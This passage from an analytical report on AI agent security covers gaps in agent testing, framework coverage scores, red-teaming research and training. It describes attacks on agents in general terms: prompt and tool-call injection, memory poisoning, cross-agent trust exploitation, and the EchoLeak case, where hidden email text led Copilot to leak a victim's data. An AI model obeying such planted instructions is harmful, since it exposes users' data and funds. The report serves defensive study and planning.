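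Sotiropoulos and colleagues overstate the evidence for some of the ten risks when they call them the lived experience of the first companies to adopt agents. EchoLeak and the Gemini case were demonstrations by researchers, and the entries most closely related to cross-agent trust have no examples. This fits the public record, which has no confirmed attacks between agents.

### How many organisations test their agents?

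The best official figures come from the UK, but they cover AI in general. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's science and technology ministry (DSIT) and the Home Office, is based on 2,112 businesses. In late 2025, 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of that group, 24% (about 7% of all businesses) had any cyber security practices for managing AI's risks. Some of the others were only considering AI and may not have needed such practices yet.

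Many of the same businesses also neglected ordinary security work. Only 13% had carried out penetration testing (trying to break into their own systems) in the previous year, and 15% had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. Part of the lag therefore has little to do with AI, since a company that never tests its email or website is unlikely to start with its agents.

Staufer and colleagues examined what the developers of 30 agents disclose. Only four agents had a published safety assessment of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. They used only public information, and only four developers sent them substantive comments, so some developers may have run tests without publishing them.

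Estimates of how many organisations use agents vary widely, largely because they count different things. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) reports that 72% of organisations have implemented agents or are scaling them up. But in another article, NeuralTrust reports that only 19% use systems that carry out tasks in their internal workflows, a definition closer to what a red team would call an agent.

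Snyk's *The End of Human Speed Security* gives a similar figure based on usage data from more than 500 customer environments, where about 18% of accounts had deployed MCP servers. Usage data doesn't depend on how respondents define "agent", but Snyk's customers buy software security tools and may not be typical.

The most direct figure on testing also comes from a vendor, NeuralTrust, which sells security for agents. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents*, only 19% of organisations conduct adversarial testing, 16% validate their AI supply chain and 25% have no AI-specific controls. These numbers point in the same direction as the official ones, but they are weak evidence of the exact size of the gap between adoption and protection, because NeuralTrust benefits from a wide one.

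### Sixteen frameworks and 193 risks

A company that follows a published framework may still miss some risks. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) scored 16 frameworks on how well they cover the risks of multi-agent systems. The study responded to NIST's request for ideas.

The researchers compiled 86 chapters on how such systems work, then used generative AI to propose about 1,700 threats. A certified specialist reviewed the threats, and the researchers organised the risks into 193 items in nine categories. Each framework scored 1 on an item if its guidance was minimal, 2 if it was moderate or indirect, and 3 if it was direct and specific. A score of at least 2 counted as covering the item.

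OWASP's agent guidance had the widest coverage, at 65.3%, but it offered direct and specific guidance on only 14.5% of the items. MITRE ATLAS covered 52.8% and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 48.7%. The responsible AI guidelines of the Defense Innovation Unit, part of the US military, scored lowest, at 6.2%. They are mainly questions about ethics and oversight, so the low score is little indication of their quality.

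The table shows average scores for the three weakest categories and the strongest. Non-determinism means an agent can respond differently to the same input.

| Category | Average of all 16 frameworks | Best framework | Its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-determinism | 1.23 | US defence department's generative AI toolkit | 1.68 |
| Data leakage | 1.34 | US defence department's generative AI toolkit | 1.71 |
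| Trust exploitation | 1.37 | MITRE ATLAS | 2.09 |
| Memory poisoning | 1.58 | OWASP | 2.12 |

In their summary, Nguyen and colleagues write that no framework covers a majority of any category, but their own scores contradict this. If a share f of the items scores at least 2, the average A is highest when all of those items score 3, so

A ≤ 1 + 2f

OWASP's average of 2.12 for memory poisoning therefore means that it covers at least 56% of that category. By the same calculation, MITRE ATLAS covers at least 54% of trust exploitation. A company that picks the right framework for each kind of risk will find more help than it would expect from the averages.

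Another weakness is that the list includes many risks nobody has observed. Nguyen and colleagues describe its contents as plausible attacks, not confirmed vulnerabilities. No framework covered five of the items, but three of these concern specialised planning methods, and another is a catch-all for "other" trust risks, which a framework could hardly address. The scores measure only what the documents contain, so a framework could score well even if nobody used it or its advice didn't work.

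### What researchers have tested

Teachers and security teams depend on published research, and that research is uneven. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, September 2026) surveys 22 red-teaming studies and 11 benchmarks. Sixteen of the studies tested single agents and six tested multi-agent systems. Only seven of the 22 tested a defence. Ten of the 11 benchmarks covered only single agents.

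The 22 studies that Baek and colleagues reviewed concentrated on prompt injection, jailbreaks (getting a model to break its own rules), memory poisoning and attacks through tools. They gave less coverage to compromises that last across sessions and to failures of human oversight. The review included only studies that had released code, data or other materials, so the field as a whole may be more balanced. Most of the studies date from 2025 or earlier, before several of the 2026 tests of persistent memory.

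The studies often disagree on what counts as a successful attack. Baek and colleagues recommend distinguishing between a change in the model's response, a change in the agent's plans or actions, and a verified harmful effect on the outside system. If these aren't distinguished, a teacher could present a changed reply and a stolen payment as equally serious.

Even careful research doesn't always lead to a simple rule. Baek and colleagues compare two studies of multi-agent networks. In one, chains of agents were particularly vulnerable to an attacker who altered their messages, but in the other, chains were among the layouts that leaked the least private information. A course that taught students to avoid chains, or to prefer them, would be wrong for one of these risks.

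### What is known about training

The evidence on training is thin. A survey by DSIT and the Home Office found that 19% of UK businesses had provided cyber security training or awareness sessions in the previous year, ranging from 14% of the smallest businesses to 84% of large ones. The sessions were for staff in general, and the survey did not record whether they covered AI agents.

OWASP offers specialists code samples, hackathons and FinBot, a capture-the-flag exercise in which participants practise attacking a system built for the purpose. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that workplaces, communities and universities use these materials, but give no figures for how many people have taken part or what they learned. OWASP has also announced an adoption challenge that offers organisations recognition and certification for putting the agentic list into practice, though it does not seem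 to reward individual testers' skill.

None of this shows whether the main professional courses and certifications cover tool-call injection, memory poisoning or cross-agent trust, or how well they teach them. The date of a syllabus gives some indication of what it covers. Material from before April 2025 predates the first public warnings about poisoned tool descriptions, and material from before 2026 predates much of the research on how poisoned memories affect later sessions.

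A course's exercises are a better guide to what it teaches than its title. Students may learn to get forbidden text out of a chatbot without tracing a false account number from an email to a saved note, and then to a payment in a later session. If the invoice company wanted to hire a tester, it could ask whether the candidate had practised on a system with tools, lasting memory and several agents.

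### Possible reasons for the lag

Split responsibility is among the best-documented explanations for the lag. One company usually supplies the model, another builds the agent, and a customer connects it to company data. The AI Agent Index website describes the result as fragmented accountability. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building agents, such as those from Zapier and Salesforce, generally offer safeguards as optional modules. Seven of 13 business agents had options for safeguards but no documented sandboxing, which isolates an agent from other systems. When researchers reported weaknesses in LangChain and AutoGen, the developers likewise left others to vet the tools. These examples don't directly show that split responsibility causes companies to test less, but that is a reasonable inference, since each party can assume that another has done the work.

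Companies also appear to approve AI systems under pressure. In a survey of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers in 23 countries, 67% had felt pressure to approve AI despite security concerns (Knowles, 2026, *TrendAI flags agentic AI risks in enterprise deployment*). One in seven described their concerns as "extreme" but said the organisation had overridden them to keep up with competitors and internal demand. TrendAI sells security products, and respondents may blame others for decisions they supported at the time. Lack of money seems a weaker explanation, because Snyk reports that 76% of organisations had increased their AI security budgets over the past year.

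Testers still use methods designed for chatbots. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that in PyRIT's tests, any roles, memories or permissions exist only as statements in the conversation. If a tester tells a model that it is an administrator and the model agrees to open a restricted database, the test hasn't shown whether the database would grant it access. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a similar pattern among developers, many of whom focus their safety work on the language model and disclose little about the agent built on it.

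Those methods give less assurance when an agent works for a long time. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* reports that multi-turn attacks succeeded up to 92% of the time in tests of eight open-weight models, and that protections designed for single turns were less reliable in long sessions with memory and tools. Habit may keep the older methods in use, though this is only an inference. Cost could also explain their continued use, since testing a chatbot doesn't require a working copy of a company's systems.

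Some of the research also uses outdated models. The Cloud Security Alliance's June 2026 evaluation of PyRIT used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and Paul and Nandy tested defences on models from 2024. How this affects practice is unclear, because newer models can be more or less resistant to attacks than the ones they replace.

Poor logs may slow learning too. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents offered no monitoring of their use, or only a notice when the user reached a limit, while ten provided detailed records of their actions. Microsoft's testers found that most of the deployed systems they attacked could not monitor behaviour across a session. According to Baek and colleagues, investigators can reproduce an attack only if they know the model and tool versions, the agent's permissions, what was in its memory at the start and how the agents were connected. These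 documented gaps may deprive courses of real cases to teach, since a company can't explain an attack it can't reconstruct, but this is an inference.

Another explanation is that products change faster than courses. The rapid change in products is well documented. For example, Microsoft added seven categories to its taxonomy after 14 months, including one for the abuse of MCP and plugins, so a course based on the first version would have lacked that category. But there is no good evidence on how often providers update their courses.

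Teachers' concern that detailed material could help attackers is reasonable and may influence what some courses include, but it is the weakest explanation for the lag. All 22 studies that Baek and colleagues examined had released code, prompts, data or other materials, and OWASP openly publishes practical exercises. Instructors can also use a practice system with invented data and no connection to real accounts.

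### Do the old principles already cover the problem?

A sceptic could argue that the lag matters less than it seems because companies already have the principles they need. Least privilege gives each person or program only the access its work requires, and separation of duties prevents anyone from completing a sensitive transaction alone. Hardy described the confused deputy problem and a remedy for it in 1988.

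ICAEW describes a UK AI Security Institute report on an incident in which human review and good security practice were critical to limiting the damage. ICAEW still recommends training that covers the AI scenarios staff may face in their own jobs. Human review is less dependable than this case might suggest, since Microsoft's red team defeated human approval more consistently than it defeated any other control.

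Least privilege works well against tool-call injection when the attack needs permissions the agent lacks, but less well when the harmful action is one the agent is normally allowed to take. In EchoLeak, hidden text in an email caused Copilot to leak data using the victim's own access, without the victim clicking on anything. Sotiropoulos concludes that zero trust, which means checking every access request, even from inside the company, still matters but is not enough alone.

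Sotiropoulos would add least privilege adapted to agents, content validation, usage monitoring and separation of duties. Most of these are also old principles, so the disagreement is partly about how to apply them. Ordinary permissions depend on who is acting, but an agent also needs permissions that depend on where its information came from, as in CaMeL.

To defend against hostile tools, companies can borrow inventories, pinned versions and signatures from software supply chain security, but a malware scan won't catch a poisoned tool description. The person approving a tool has to read its description as instructions to the agent, which is a new task for many security teams.

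Least privilege is weakest against memory poisoning. The records agent is supposed to write notes, so saving a false one breaks no access rule. The accountant's habit of phoning a supplier before changing its bank details would still protect the payment, but wouldn't help with false memories that don't lead to a transaction, such as the recommendations that companies tried to plant in people's assistants.

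Old principles such as authentication and independent policy checks also help considerably in controlling cross-agent trust. Separation of duties needs more care, because two agents that rely on the same poisoned note provide only one check.

A security principle protects companies only if they apply it to their agents. In the UK survey, 73% of businesses restricted administrator rights to specific users, but only 30% had assessed their cyber security risks in the previous year. Companies that haven't done this assessment may not know which of their agents' permissions are dangerous.
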